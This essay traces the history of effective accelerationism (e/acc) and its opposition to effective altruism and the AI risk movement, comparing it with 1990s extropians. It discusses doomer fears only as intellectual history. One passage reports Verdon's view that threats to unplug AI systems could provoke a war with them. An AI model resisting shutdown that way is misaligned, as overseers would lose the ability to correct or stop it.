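# Is effective accelerationism new? Its opposition to the AI risk movement, compared with the techno-optimism of the 1990s

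## What effective accelerationism is and what is said to be new in it

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement whose supporters hold that technology, and above all artificial intelligence (AI), should advance as fast as possible. It began in 2022 among a handful of pseudonymous Twitter accounts, and by the end of 2023 well-known investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their online profiles. Supporters call people who fear an AI catastrophe "doomers" and those who want to slow technology down "decels", short for decelerationists.

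Techno-optimism, the belief that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and should face few restraints, is much older than effective accelerationism (e/acc). The extropians, a circle of futurists that formed in 1988, hoped to overcome human limits through technology and free markets. In 1995 two British critics, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, attacked Silicon Valley's mix of counterculture and free-market belief as the "Californian Ideology". People who write about e/acc therefore disagree over whether it is new. Some think it is the optimism of the 1990s relabeled, while others think it adds something, above all an organized opponent with a name.

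### The movement and its name

The best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum machine learning at Google and posted on Twitter as "Beff Jezos", a play on Jeff Bezos. *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023. By then he had left Google and co-founded Extropic, a company that designs chips for AI.

Jezos and bayeslord (the pseudonym of another founder) set out the doctrine as a list of short points in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). Much of the list is a case for markets. They borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They apply it to companies, technologies and cultures, arguing that a civilization finds what works faster when people try more varied things. In their view, regulation reduces variety and so slows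 adaptation. They also think it cannot work for long, because a regulator has to steer a chaotic system with partial information and a simple model of it. They conclude that the free market should find the uses for new technologies.

They go further than most defenders of markets, writing that intelligence need not stay in biological bodies and will have to leave them to spread to the stars. This is more Verdon's own conviction than a requirement for joining the movement. The founders also don't reject all work on making AI safe; bayeslord has said that he values "reliability engineering" and objects to being guided by fear.

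The name combines "effective altruism" and "accelerationism". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and it has become a large funder of work on AI risk. Verdon recalled in an online discussion in early 2023 that EA was popular "and we decided to troll them a bit" (transcript at diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023).

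Accelerationism comes from philosophy. In the 1990s Nick Land, then at the University of Warwick in England, described capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and would end with machine intelligence surpassing and eliminating humanity. Later writers developed left-wing and right-wing versions of the idea. Jezos and bayeslord credit Land in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they expect the process to end in a greater civilization. Andreessen said in the 2023 discussion that most accelerationists, left or right, want to speed things up in order to break them, while he wants growth.

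### The opponent

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Effective altruists ask how many people a cause would help, whether others already work on it, whether the good would happen anyway, and whether tests show that the method works.

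The same arithmetic led part of the movement to AI. If a research program lowered the chance of human extinction by a hundredth of one percentage point, then with eight billion people alive it would save 0.0001 × 8 billion, or 800,000, lives in expectation. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, estimates that EA has saved about 340,000 lives through the charity evaluator GiveWell, mostly those of young children in poor countries. Longtermists, the effective altruists who give great weight to future generations, get a far larger figure for the value of preventing extinction. But these calculations depend on the hundredth of a point, which nobody can measure. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, argues more generally that effective altruists are good at putting percentages on their doubts inside a model but bad at doubting the model itself.

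The AI risk movement consists of the researchers, institutes, funders and campaigners who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and work to prevent it. It overlaps with EA, but parts of it are older. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to AI risk in 2005, four years before Giving What We Can existed.

Its largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million,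 about as much as in all of 2025. It changed its name because it wanted to work with more donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna that year, across all causes. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and a fund that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances gave about $35 million.

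Much of this money goes to research institutes. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The movement also includes campaigners. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports on the movement's election spending.

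The number of people is small compared with the money. Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from some 400 three years earlier, and about 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. These rough estimates leave out researchers who divide their time between safety and other work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the safety staff inside the AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. People who work on safety can still attract attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the public alarm in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, posted his resignation and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent.

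AI safety may receive more money from Anthropic and its co-founders, though it is only one of the causes that could benefit. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Critics of the movement had described such a network before the largest sums arrived. Fortune (2025) summarized the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, who counts hundreds of groups that favor strict rules or a moratorium and traces much of their funding to a few EA donors, over $1 billion in all. Coefficient Giving's own accounts support her claim that the funding is concentrated, since this one funder now expects to commit that much in a year. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, went further and concluded from her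 research that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Grant totals cannot show that, because people may fear a technology for their own reasons even while a rich foundation pays others to study its dangers.

How much EA and AI safety overlap depends on whether one looks at funding or belief. Effective altruists also pay for mosquito nets, campaigns against lead paint and pro-housing groups, and Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI. Many newcomers to AI safety have no interest in EA, and Olvera, who knows both circles from the inside, thinks the field is becoming a separate movement. She also calls the people who put the chance of human extinction above 50 percent a loud minority. MacAskill himself found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known book from that wing, disappointing.

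Rao sees a single "EA formation" that runs through philanthropy, the rationalist blogs, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He considers arguments over membership irrelevant because what matters to him is who learned to think in its way. This fairly describes a shared intellectual style, but it also makes the opponent very easy to enlarge, since almost anyone who quantifies their worries about AI can be counted as part of it.

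### Four claims of novelty and the case against them

The strongest support for the claim that e/acc's opponent is what is new comes from its founders' memories. They met in late-night audio chats on Twitter, where, Verdon recalled, "we started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. Nadia Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), thought e/acc was clearer about what it opposed than what it supported, and she gave a historical reason why such a quarrel had not happened before. In past technological revolutions, the people who built a new machine promoted it, and others raised doubts later. With AI, many of the builders called for caution before the technology had done any demonstrable harm. Earlier optimists argued with regulators and critics outside the industry, whereas e/acc's supporters argue with colleagues, some of whom have a billion-dollar funder behind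 them. The quarrel with EAs and AI safety gave e/acc its name, most of its insults and the occasion for its founding.

There is some evidence against this. Jezos and bayeslord mention EA only once in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in passing, though they add a few replies to "AGI alarmists" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most tasks). Asparouhova also doubted that the dispute over AI safety explained e/acc's spread among technologists who had nothing to do with AI. She attributed its spread among them to weariness after years of public criticism of the tech industry.

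Unlike ordinary free-market optimism, e/acc also draws on physics to justify growth. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter driven by an outside energy source can settle into forms suited to absorbing and dissipating that energy, which he called dissipative adaptation. Jezos and bayeslord treat life as one such form. In their account, evolution then favors whatever replicates best, intelligence finds energy faster than evolution can, and capitalism steers resources toward the organizations that find still more. They conclude that growth continues what physics already favors, so e/acc follows the "will of the universe". If the argument worked, it would justify growth without any appeal to human welfare, and an opponent could not answer it by showing that people would end up worse off.

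The way the movement organized is also said to be new. Verdon called e/acc a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity", a meme being an idea or joke that spreads as people copy it. By bayeslord's account, the founders were too busy to write long rebuttals, so they published bare principles and hinted at the rest on Twitter, and the vagueness left critics little to attack. The movement had no dues, office or membership list, and anyone could join by adding "e/acc" to their display name. It began as a conversation among perhaps twenty people at three or four in the morning and reached some of the most powerful investors in California in about a year.

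The last claim is that AI now works, whereas the extropians argued about thinking machines that nobody knew how to build. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public could see what AI might do, and The New Atlantis dates the AI risk movement's sudden prominence from that moment. Now that AI works, people who argue for or against speeding it up are taking sides on particular laws, chips and companies, with money at stake. But this is a change in e/acc's circumstances, and its founders had launched the movement six months before ChatGPT appeared.

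People who hold the rebranding view, that e/acc is earlier market and technology optimism under a new label, can also cite the founders. In the 2023 discussion recorded by diyhpl.us, bayeslord said the beliefs "were already there in a lot of people", and that he and his friends gave them a joke label that went viral. In the same conversation, Andreessen defined e/acc as the view that the problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that society needed more technology and more economic growth as fast as possible. Verdon replied, "Nailed it." This definition doesn't mention effective altruists, entropy or AI, and an optimist of 1995 could have agreed with it.

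A veteran of the extropian mailing lists was pleased by how much e/acc resembled them. He wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that e/acc is mostly about AI for now, but really about everything those lists used to discuss, from nanotechnology to mind uploading. Asparouhova, who welcomed the movement, conceded that "acceleration" in the abstract was hard to tell from the "disruption" that startups preached in the 2010s, and saw the difference in tactics.

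### Two questions

Both camps can be right about the facts and still talk past each other, because a trait can be new without being important. A trait is an important novelty only if earlier techno-optimists lacked it and e/acc would be quite different without it.

The insult "decel" is new, since nobody used the word this way in the 1990s. But optimists of that time had "Luddite", and a supporter who went back to it would lose a joke but no arguments. Trust in markets is essential to e/acc, although the extropians had it more than thirty years earlier. Without it, e/acc's supporters would have no reason to prefer competing companies to a large government program, which might also build AI very fast.

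Historians can settle the first question from old magazines and mailing lists. The second is harder because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2022 without effective altruism. The best evidence comes from supporters who lacked the trait and still counted as e/acc, as Andreessen did with a definition that left out both the opponent and the physics. But that was one friendly exchange with a famous investor whom the founders had good reason to welcome, and it happened before governments and campaign donors joined the dispute.

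## The launch on Twitter in 2022

Guillaume Verdon announced effective accelerationism in May 2022, tweeting as Beff Jezos that it was a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. According to Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, several users replied by asking what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that "accelerationism" had become a buzzword.

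The two founding texts came out of the founders' late-night audio chats. Verdon told Manifold, a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, in July 2026 that after one long session he and some other regulars decided to write notes. A user called Swarthy published the result in May 2022. Verdon then spent his last two weeks of vacation before starting his company, Extropic, writing a fuller statement with bayeslord, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which appeared in July 2022. Both texts predate ChatGPT and the public quarrel over pausing AI, so they are good evidence of whom the founders opposed before most people had heard of the dispute.

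### Whom the founding posts oppose

In *E/acc rising*, a December 2023 essay about the labels technologists give themselves, Santiago Cortés quoted an e/acc manifesto. It is probably Swarthy's, because its wording differs from that of the July notes. In the lines she quoted, the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped" and "going back is not an option". She summarized the remedy as building systems of stewardship so that some kind of consciousness, human or not, survives the expansion. These lines are directed against anyone who hopes to stop or turn back, a description that fits environmentalists and trade unionists as well as effective altruists.

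Jezos and bayeslord were more specific two months later. Their *Notes* consist of 36 short points, which divide by subject like this:

| Subject | Points |
|---|---|
| Physics and evolution, ending with capitalism as a form of intelligence | 10 |
| The movement's aims | 3 |
| Markets and variety against top-down control | 12 |
| Intelligence leaving biological bodies | 4 |
| Replies to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" | 7 |

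Twelve of the 36 points criticize top-down control, more than any other target. The last of these twelve contains the only mention of EA, and it criticizes the "anti-AGI factions of EA", not EA as a whole. A footnote spells out the abbreviation, so the writers apparently didn't expect every reader to know it. Together, this point and the seven replies make eight of the 36, or 22 percent, that concern EA or people alarmed about AI.

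The twelve points make a general case against planners. Besides arguing that a regulator knows too little, Jezos and bayeslord claim that even total surveillance, for which their example is the Chinese Communist Party, would not help, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to models that a person can understand. They add that a hierarchy fails badly if someone corrupts the people at the top, and that information gets worse as it moves up. In their view, a planner therefore tends to make society more uniform so that it is easier to manage, and a more adaptable rival eventually overtakes that society. None of this argument depends on AI, and the extropians, who counted "spontaneous order" among their principles, could have published most of it in 1992.

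The founders also had in mind the hierarchy of large tech companies, where many of them worked. Verdon said in a Twitter audio chat in March 2023 that e/acc began when talented engineers felt "crushed by top-down bureaucracy". According to Asparouhova, he said in a later chat that such companies taught engineers to hate themselves and that he had wanted an ideology in which builders were the heroes. He had left his own job after three years, sold his car and moved back in with his parents, and he eventually took out a loan to start a company. Much of this origin story is about how companies treated engineers, although the movement would soon be known for fighting AI safety.

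The seven replies to "AGI alarmists" hardly address what the alarmists fear. People in the AI risk movement worry that a very capable AI would pursue goals its makers never intended and that nobody could stop it. Jezos and bayeslord answer a different worry, that something other than humans might inherit the future. They argue that staying attached to the human form is like believing that the sun goes around the earth, and that no higher species would exist if every earlier one had feared its successors. They also consider whether an unconscious intelligence might take over, and reply that conscious ones would outcompete it, but they offer no evidence.

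In this part, e/acc's founders argue against transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. The *Notes* name it twice and EA once. Since the extropians were transhumanists, the founders were partly arguing with their predecessors, whom they thought too attached to human beings. They overstated the disagreement, because many extropians looked forward to moving their minds into computers.

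The argument for variety also fails against the AI risk movement's claim that one failure could kill everyone. Variety works for companies because one that makes a terrible mistake goes bankrupt while its competitors survive, so a society can tolerate many failures for the sake of a few great successes. If an AI failure killed everyone, no competitors would be left to learn from it. In 2022 the founders didn't say why they thought such a failure impossible.

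### From planners to doomers

The name e/acc suggests a movement opposed to effective altruism (EA), although the *Notes* argue mainly against planners. Asparouhova called the name a jab at EA, and Mother Jones described the movement as a repudiation of EA. Verdon, who had admitted choosing the name to troll EAs, told Manifold in 2026 that it was a response to EA, but he immediately added that e/acc was really a whole framework built up from physics.

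Within a year, the founders devoted much more time to the quarrel suggested by the name. In March 2023 Verdon and bayeslord, both still anonymous, appeared on the podcast Moment of Zen in an episode called *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, which lasted more than two hours. The episode notes give each subject's starting time. The differences between e/acc and EA took 15 minutes, the case for AI safety took 18, and why AI safety is "the wrong frame" took about seven. The hidden costs of dwelling on dangers took 14 minutes, and whether humans are now in the position of the Neanderthals took nine. These subjects filled about half of the first 129 minutes, compared with 22 percent of the points in the *Notes*. The comparison is rough, and some of the change is due to the hosts, who had billed the episode as a debate on AI safety. Another 19 minutes went to the older theme of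 e/acc as a movement that works from the bottom up.

Two events in November 2022 help to explain the change. The release of ChatGPT put AI risk in the news, and the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX disgraced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of EA's largest donors. EA was suddenly more relevant to what the founders cared about and much easier to mock.

Later accounts present e/acc as opposed to the AI risk movement from the start. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale said that Verdon had started e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to the degrowth and doomer movements. By July 2026 Verdon was describing it as an "ideological counterbalance". He told Hsu that when he came to the San Francisco Bay Area, fear of AI was the only ideology there and every AI company shared it.

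He dated his arrival to a little over three years before the interview, which would be the first half of 2023, months after the *Notes* went online. He may have been counting loosely, but the description fits the movement of 2023, with its podcasts and famous supporters, better than it fits the people who complained about their managers in 2022. His remark from early 2023 about "ripping on EAs and AI safety" in the first chats is better evidence about the founding, since he made it within a year of the event. Together with the *Notes*, it suggests that EA was a favorite subject of the founders' jokes before they argued mainly against it.

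The arguments changed little between 2022 and 2026. The 2022 argument was that "attempts at top-down control" suppressed variety, and in 2026 Verdon said that "the doomers are trying to kill variance". He also used the earlier point about corrupting the people at the top of a hierarchy to criticize Anthropic, which he considers a product of EA and doomer thinking. Verdon argued that even if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a good person, someone worse could take over the company and would then hold the most powerful tool in the world.

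Hsu linked the two targets, and Verdon accepted his argument. Hsu argued that if one country kept building AI while the others stopped, it would win, so people who want to control AI need a world government. That government would have to control the laboratories, and whoever ran it could then control everyone else. Verdon added that such a position would attract exactly the people who should not have it. By this reasoning, anyone who wants to slow AI down is advocating central planning, whether or not they intend to. The weakest step is the first, that controlling AI requires a world government. Governments already limit nuclear and biological weapons without one, though imperfectly, through treaties and inspections. Many proposals for AI also require far less, such as making a handful of companies test their models.

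Hsu also put to Verdon a reply to the argument from variety: people who fear AI would accept as much variety as possible, as long as the risk of a disaster for humanity stayed low. Verdon said that we can't have both, since rare and unpredictable events also produce the great inventions. That is often true of startups, but it doesn't follow for every technology. A government can forbid experiments that make a virus more contagious and still allow vaccines.

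By 2026 Verdon had answers to the fear that AI might turn on people. He said that doomers imagine machines as greedy humans, whereas present systems have little drive to preserve themselves, since they start up, do some work from a set of notes and shut down. If that ever changed, he thought, threats to unplug the machines would be the most likely cause of a war with them. His main reply was "hyperstition", a word from Nick Land's circle for an idea that helps to make itself true. He claimed that people who think constantly about AI catastrophe steer the world toward it, much as a driver steers toward whatever he is looking at. This can happen in particular cases, since someone who studies how an AI could help with hacking may build one that is good at it. But it does not hold as a general rule, because fire drills make people think about fires without making fires more likely.

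He had also moved away from pure decentralization. He told Hsu's colleague John Greer that he now thought some balance was needed, with a central authority setting one or two broad conditions, as the Federal Reserve does with interest rates. For the time being, he still preferred no AI regulation.

In the interview, he explained how he chose his position. Twitter's algorithm rewarded posts that people violently agreed or disagreed with, he said, so opinion on any subject drifted toward two extremes. His own views might lie somewhere between safety and unlimited acceleration, but he decided to take the position exactly opposite the prevailing one and invented a character to hold it. He needed a prevailing view to oppose, so that view greatly influenced how e/acc sounded, even though most of the *Notes* does not depend on it.

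Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), a writer who fears that AI could kill everyone, came to a similar conclusion from the other side in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*. He compared e/acc to Waluigi, the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's games, with EA as Luigi. He thought that this inversion explained many of e/acc's positions and much of its rudeness. The comparison fits e/acc's tone better than its method. Effective altruists compare causes by what each dollar achieves. An exact inversion would compare ways to speed up technology by the same measure, but Jezos and bayeslord leave that choice to the market.

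### How people joined

The founders used pseudonyms, many because they feared trouble with their employers. Verdon was working on secret projects for one of Google's founders and felt watched, so he picked a name that would make people think of Amazon. He also wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his rank.

Several extropians had also changed their names. Max O'Connor became Max More, and Tom Bell wrote as T. O. Morrow. They chose these names to advertise their hopes and used them openly at parties and conferences, whereas an e/acc pseudonym hid its owner's identity. This let an engineer at a cautious company share unguarded opinions with thousands of people.

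Joining e/acc took less effort than joining the extropians. More and Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, an email list followed in 1991, and the first conference took place in 1994. A newcomer had to order the magazine, find the list or travel to a conference. An e/acc supporter only had to add "e/acc" to a Twitter profile, and everyone who later read their tweets would see it. Andreessen and Tan joined this way.

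People outside the movement found this funny. Santiago Cortés quoted a tweet that called such labels "pronouns for tech people". She also quoted the design teacher Ruby Justice Thelot, who thought that technologists liked labels like e/acc because they could use them to show that they were doing good and had a common enemy. The extropians had nothing that spread so easily, and without the label e/acc would probably have stayed a circle of friends who talked at night. The label therefore meets both tests of an important novelty. But Bitcoin enthusiasts had already used the technique in 2021, when they put glowing red eyes on their profile pictures, and any movement that started on Twitter in those years might have done something similar.

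Twitter's audio chats, called Spaces, served the same purpose for e/acc as the email list had for the extropians. Both let strangers argue about the far future at all hours. But people on the list had to write their arguments down, so an opponent could quote them a week later, while a celebrity could join a Space, speak for five minutes and leave. In a Space in March 2023, the musician Grimes warned the founders that they were "freaking people out" and pushing worried nonprofits to ask for regulation. Her warning is early evidence that e/acc's style could strengthen the opponents it was meant to defeat.

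Verdon preferred talking and tweeting to long written debate. He told Manifold that a careful post takes a long time and few people read it, whereas he could send a hundred tweets a day. He saw this as a war for space in people's minds, because policy follows opinion. According to Mowshowitz, he turned down a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and withdrew from another with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, but he later debated Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that a debate would achieve much. He thought he and Verdon agreed about what would happen if people followed e/acc's program and disagreed only about whether that would be good. By 2026 Verdon was offering to debate anyone and was giving interviews at Lighthaven, a conference center in Berkeley that the rationalist community uses. Greer told Verdon that one person there had objected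 to giving him a platform.

Other habits had clear precedents. More published his *Extropian Principles* as a short list and kept revising it through the 1990s, so the *Notes* followed an existing format. The extropians called people who accept death as natural "deathists", much as e/acc supporters used the insults "decel" and "safetycel". In November 2023 e/acc supporters danced to a set by Grimes in a San Francisco nightclub under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". They also held hackathons, where programmers build something in a day or two. These events were livelier than an extropian conference but left less written work, since speakers at the conferences prepared papers.

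E/acc was more open to variants than extropianism, which had an institute, a board and an official statement of principles. Nobody owned "e/acc", so anyone could start a variant, and by late 2023 Santiago Cortés had counted at least seven, each with its own prefix or slogan.

The most substantial variant came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. His November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization or democracy. Buterin agreed with e/acc that technology had done enormous good and that delay does harm. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and he wanted to favor inventions that help people protect themselves over those that help attackers. His examples included vaccines, better air filtering and secure software. He also considered AI different from earlier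 technologies, since it could become a new kind of mind more capable than ours, and he took the danger of extinction seriously.

D/acc kept e/acc's suffix and its distrust of concentrated power but accepted the AI risk movement's main concern. This complicates the view that e/acc is defined by its enemy, because a movement with a similar label partly sided with that enemy. It is also awkward for e/acc's founders, because Buterin would agree with much of Verdon's reasoning. Verdon argues for open-source AI and widely spread computing power because a large gap in capabilities lets one party dominate another. The two disagree about whether a market left alone will produce defensive technology fast enough.

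E/acc was so loose that it is hard to call it a movement. Mike Solana, a tech publisher who defended Verdon, called it just a funny meme in favor of technology. Mowshowitz replied that a meme would not come with several manifestos, badges of loyalty and a declaration that everyone who disagrees is an enemy. His description fits the core group better than Solana's does, but most people with the label had done nothing more than type it.

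Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of the network, so there are few figures on it. Verdon had 67,100 Twitter followers in December 2023. Asparouhova mentions an informal Twitter poll in which supporters split about evenly between left and right, which is some evidence against the idea that e/acc began as a wing of the Republican Party. Mowshowitz cites surveys in which perhaps 15 percent of people with the label endorsed what he takes to be Verdon's position, that progress could justify even human extinction. Some of his readers objected that he had misread Verdon, who wants consciousness to grow and expects markets to keep AI useful to people. Either way, most people who used the name were evidently attracted by something other than the founder's philosophy.

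*Forbes* revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023 by matching recordings of his voice. Mowshowitz found nobody who defended the decision to identify him, and condemned it too, although he believed Verdon's program might kill Mowshowitz and everyone he loved. Verdon confirmed the story, declared victory and began to promote Extropic under his own name. The exposure did him little harm because he no longer had an employer to hide his identity from.

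### The label fades

In *What is up with e/acc* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, asked whether there were many effective accelerationists. She wrote that documentary makers kept looking for them, and that one recent film had given Verdon perhaps more screen time than any other optimist, yet she could think of very few notable ones. The three or so she had spoken to each had unusual views. She suspected that e/acc barely existed and persisted because it met other people's needs. In her account, journalists wanted someone to put opposite the AI risk movement, people who worried about AI were annoyed by e/acc and talked about it, and trolls enjoyed playing the villain.

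The replies she received on the forum conflict, and most came from a community that fears AI and has little contact with e/acc. One person recalled large e/acc meetups in London that had stopped, though smaller ones continued under other names. Another agreed that e/acc had been a brief meme and had died. A supporter who said Verdon had inspired him replied that he knew plenty of others on Twitter (now X), though they did not always use the label. Earlier comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread called *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, described the group as smallish, with some influence on Twitter and few concrete achievements.

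These reports agree that the name has become less common than the opinion. This could be checked with a yearly count of profiles containing "e/acc", but no such count seems to exist. Verdon still uses the name and told Manifold that he wanted to expand the movement. He described startup founders in San Francisco as leaning toward e/acc and Berkeley as the home of the doomers.

One person who answered Grace suggested that the movement faded because its members had nothing to do. On this account, a movement lasts if it gives people tasks that feel important and set them apart from others, and posting on Twitter doesn't do either for long. The comparison with other groups supports this. Effective altruists can pledge a tenth of their income, apply for grants or work at an institute funded by Coefficient Giving. Extropians could write for the magazine or speak at a conference, and some arranged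 to have their bodies frozen after death.

People can follow Verdon's advice without going to e/acc meetings. When Hsu asked what a talented and frightened young man should do, Verdon told him to find the work that would most increase the energy civilization can capture and use. That could mean working at a rocket company, at an AI laboratory or in biotechnology, or going back to school to study biophysics. This is decent career advice, but an ambitious engineer in California would probably have done the same anyway, and his employer doesn't care whether he calls it e/acc. Verdon says that people write to thank him because they founded companies instead of joining an AI safety laboratory. They may well be sincere, but running a company gives them less reason to attend meetups.

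The e/acc label may also have faded because the movement succeeded. "And we won, right? At least for now," Verdon told Greer about the effort to keep governments from regulating AI too heavily. If he is right, supporters could drop the label because people with power had adopted their position, and it should return when stricter laws become likely. If e/acc instead faded because it gave its members nothing to do, lobbyists and companies would oppose those laws under other names.

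When the extropians' institute closed in 2006, its board, too, said that its mission was essentially complete. That was 18 years after the first issue of their magazine, whereas people were asking whether e/acc still existed about four years after the first tweet.

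## The extropians and the origin of the AI risk movement

If effective accelerationism is new because it has an organized opponent, then its nearest forerunners, the extropians, should not have had one. They had many opponents in the 1990s, from religious conservatives to environmental groups, but none was a movement about the dangers of AI. Some of the people who later built that movement came from the extropians' circle, and the most important of them wrote on their email list.

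### Whom the extropians opposed

Much of what the extropians opposed was conditions and ideas rather than a group of people. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) rejected aging and death as limits on human life, along with religious dogma, defeatism and "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts". His seven principles name no rival organization, and he wrote that extropians would rather be for things than against them.

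The extropians' most concrete enemy was the state. An interviewee in The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* called extropianism "extremely hostile to the State", particularly to taxes. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recorded the complaint that governments were slowing research in crucial areas. More's reasons resemble those that e/acc's founders gave in 2022. He thought that no group of experts could understand an economy made up of people like themselves, and that a society learns more from many simultaneous experiments than from one central plan. But he also favored "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and said that extropians did not want technological advance for its own sake, a position that would seem timid to an e/acc supporter who wants AI as fast as possible.

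*The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper The Observer (McClellan, 1995), described environmentalists as "great enemies of the Extropian struggle", and More accused them of often exaggerating on purpose. He accepted that pollution was a problem, since he expected to live long enough to suffer from it. He proposed turning the oceans and the air into private property so that nobody could pollute them for free.

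Environmental groups were organized and much larger than the extropians, who had about 360 paying members and another 500 people following the email list. The Extropy Institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment. But environmental groups probably didn't return the extropians' hostility. Greenpeace had little reason to campaign against such a small group, and its own campaigns were not about AI.

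Other techno-optimists had similar enemies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would become the best-known person warning about AI, grew up among these techno-optimists. In *Raised in Technophilia*, a memoir on Read the Sequences, he recalls reading *A Step Farther Out* by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle when he was nine. The book was a reply to people who expected the world to run out of resources and people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. Yudkowsky divided the world into the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the sort of people who had once opposed vaccines and steam engines. When someone said that technology had risks as well as benefits, he assumed they were either looking for applause or trying to get a technology banned. E/acc supporters talk about "decels" in much the same way.

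As late as 2002, an extropian could list the movement's enemies and leave out people who worried about AI. That September, in *Enemies, enemies all around*, the science fiction writer Charlie Stross (2002) tried to name everyone who might feel threatened by transhumanism. He listed religious conservatives, who might feel obliged to stop people from postponing heaven; politicians, who find it easier to ban a technology than to regulate parts of it; workers who dislike change; families who owe their position to inherited rank; and poorer countries that would fall further behind. He said the list was incomplete. Still, Yudkowsky had by then been running an institute concerned with the behavior of superintelligent AI for two years, and extropians knew him as a fellow extropian.

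### Worry about AI on the extropian list

Yudkowsky was on the list by November 1996, when he was 17. That month he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom) in *Fortune*. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) explained that several extropians had talked about contacting this person but none had. He wanted to tell them about technologies for increasing intelligence, which he thought were far more powerful than nanotechnology.

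Earlier evidence is missing because the public archive begins in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server and More (1996) posted *The Extropian Principles* for newer subscribers. Before that, only paying members could read the list, and nobody archived its early years. When another subscriber told him this, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Someone may have warned the extropians about AI in 1992, but there is now no good way to find out.

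Yudkowsky's own worry began with nanotechnology. In 1997 or 1998, some fellow optimists argued that it would be easy to defend against hostile nanomachines, perhaps with impenetrable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. According to his Read the Sequences memoir, by the end of the argument he had noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth might die out. He decided to go "full steam ahead on AI", as he had already been planning to do, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, and did not conclude that anyone should slow down.

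In April 1999 he announced a new email list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and progress outruns prediction. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, wrote that they wanted it "as fast as possible". He excluded any discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle, and sent people who wanted that back to the extropians, whose list he called the parent of his own. He also planned to relax the entry requirements for "any random millionaire" who showed an interest. (The list's charter dates its launch to Sunday, March 11, and later chronologies repeat this. But March 11 was a Thursday that year, and the announcement itself gives April 11, which was a Sunday.)

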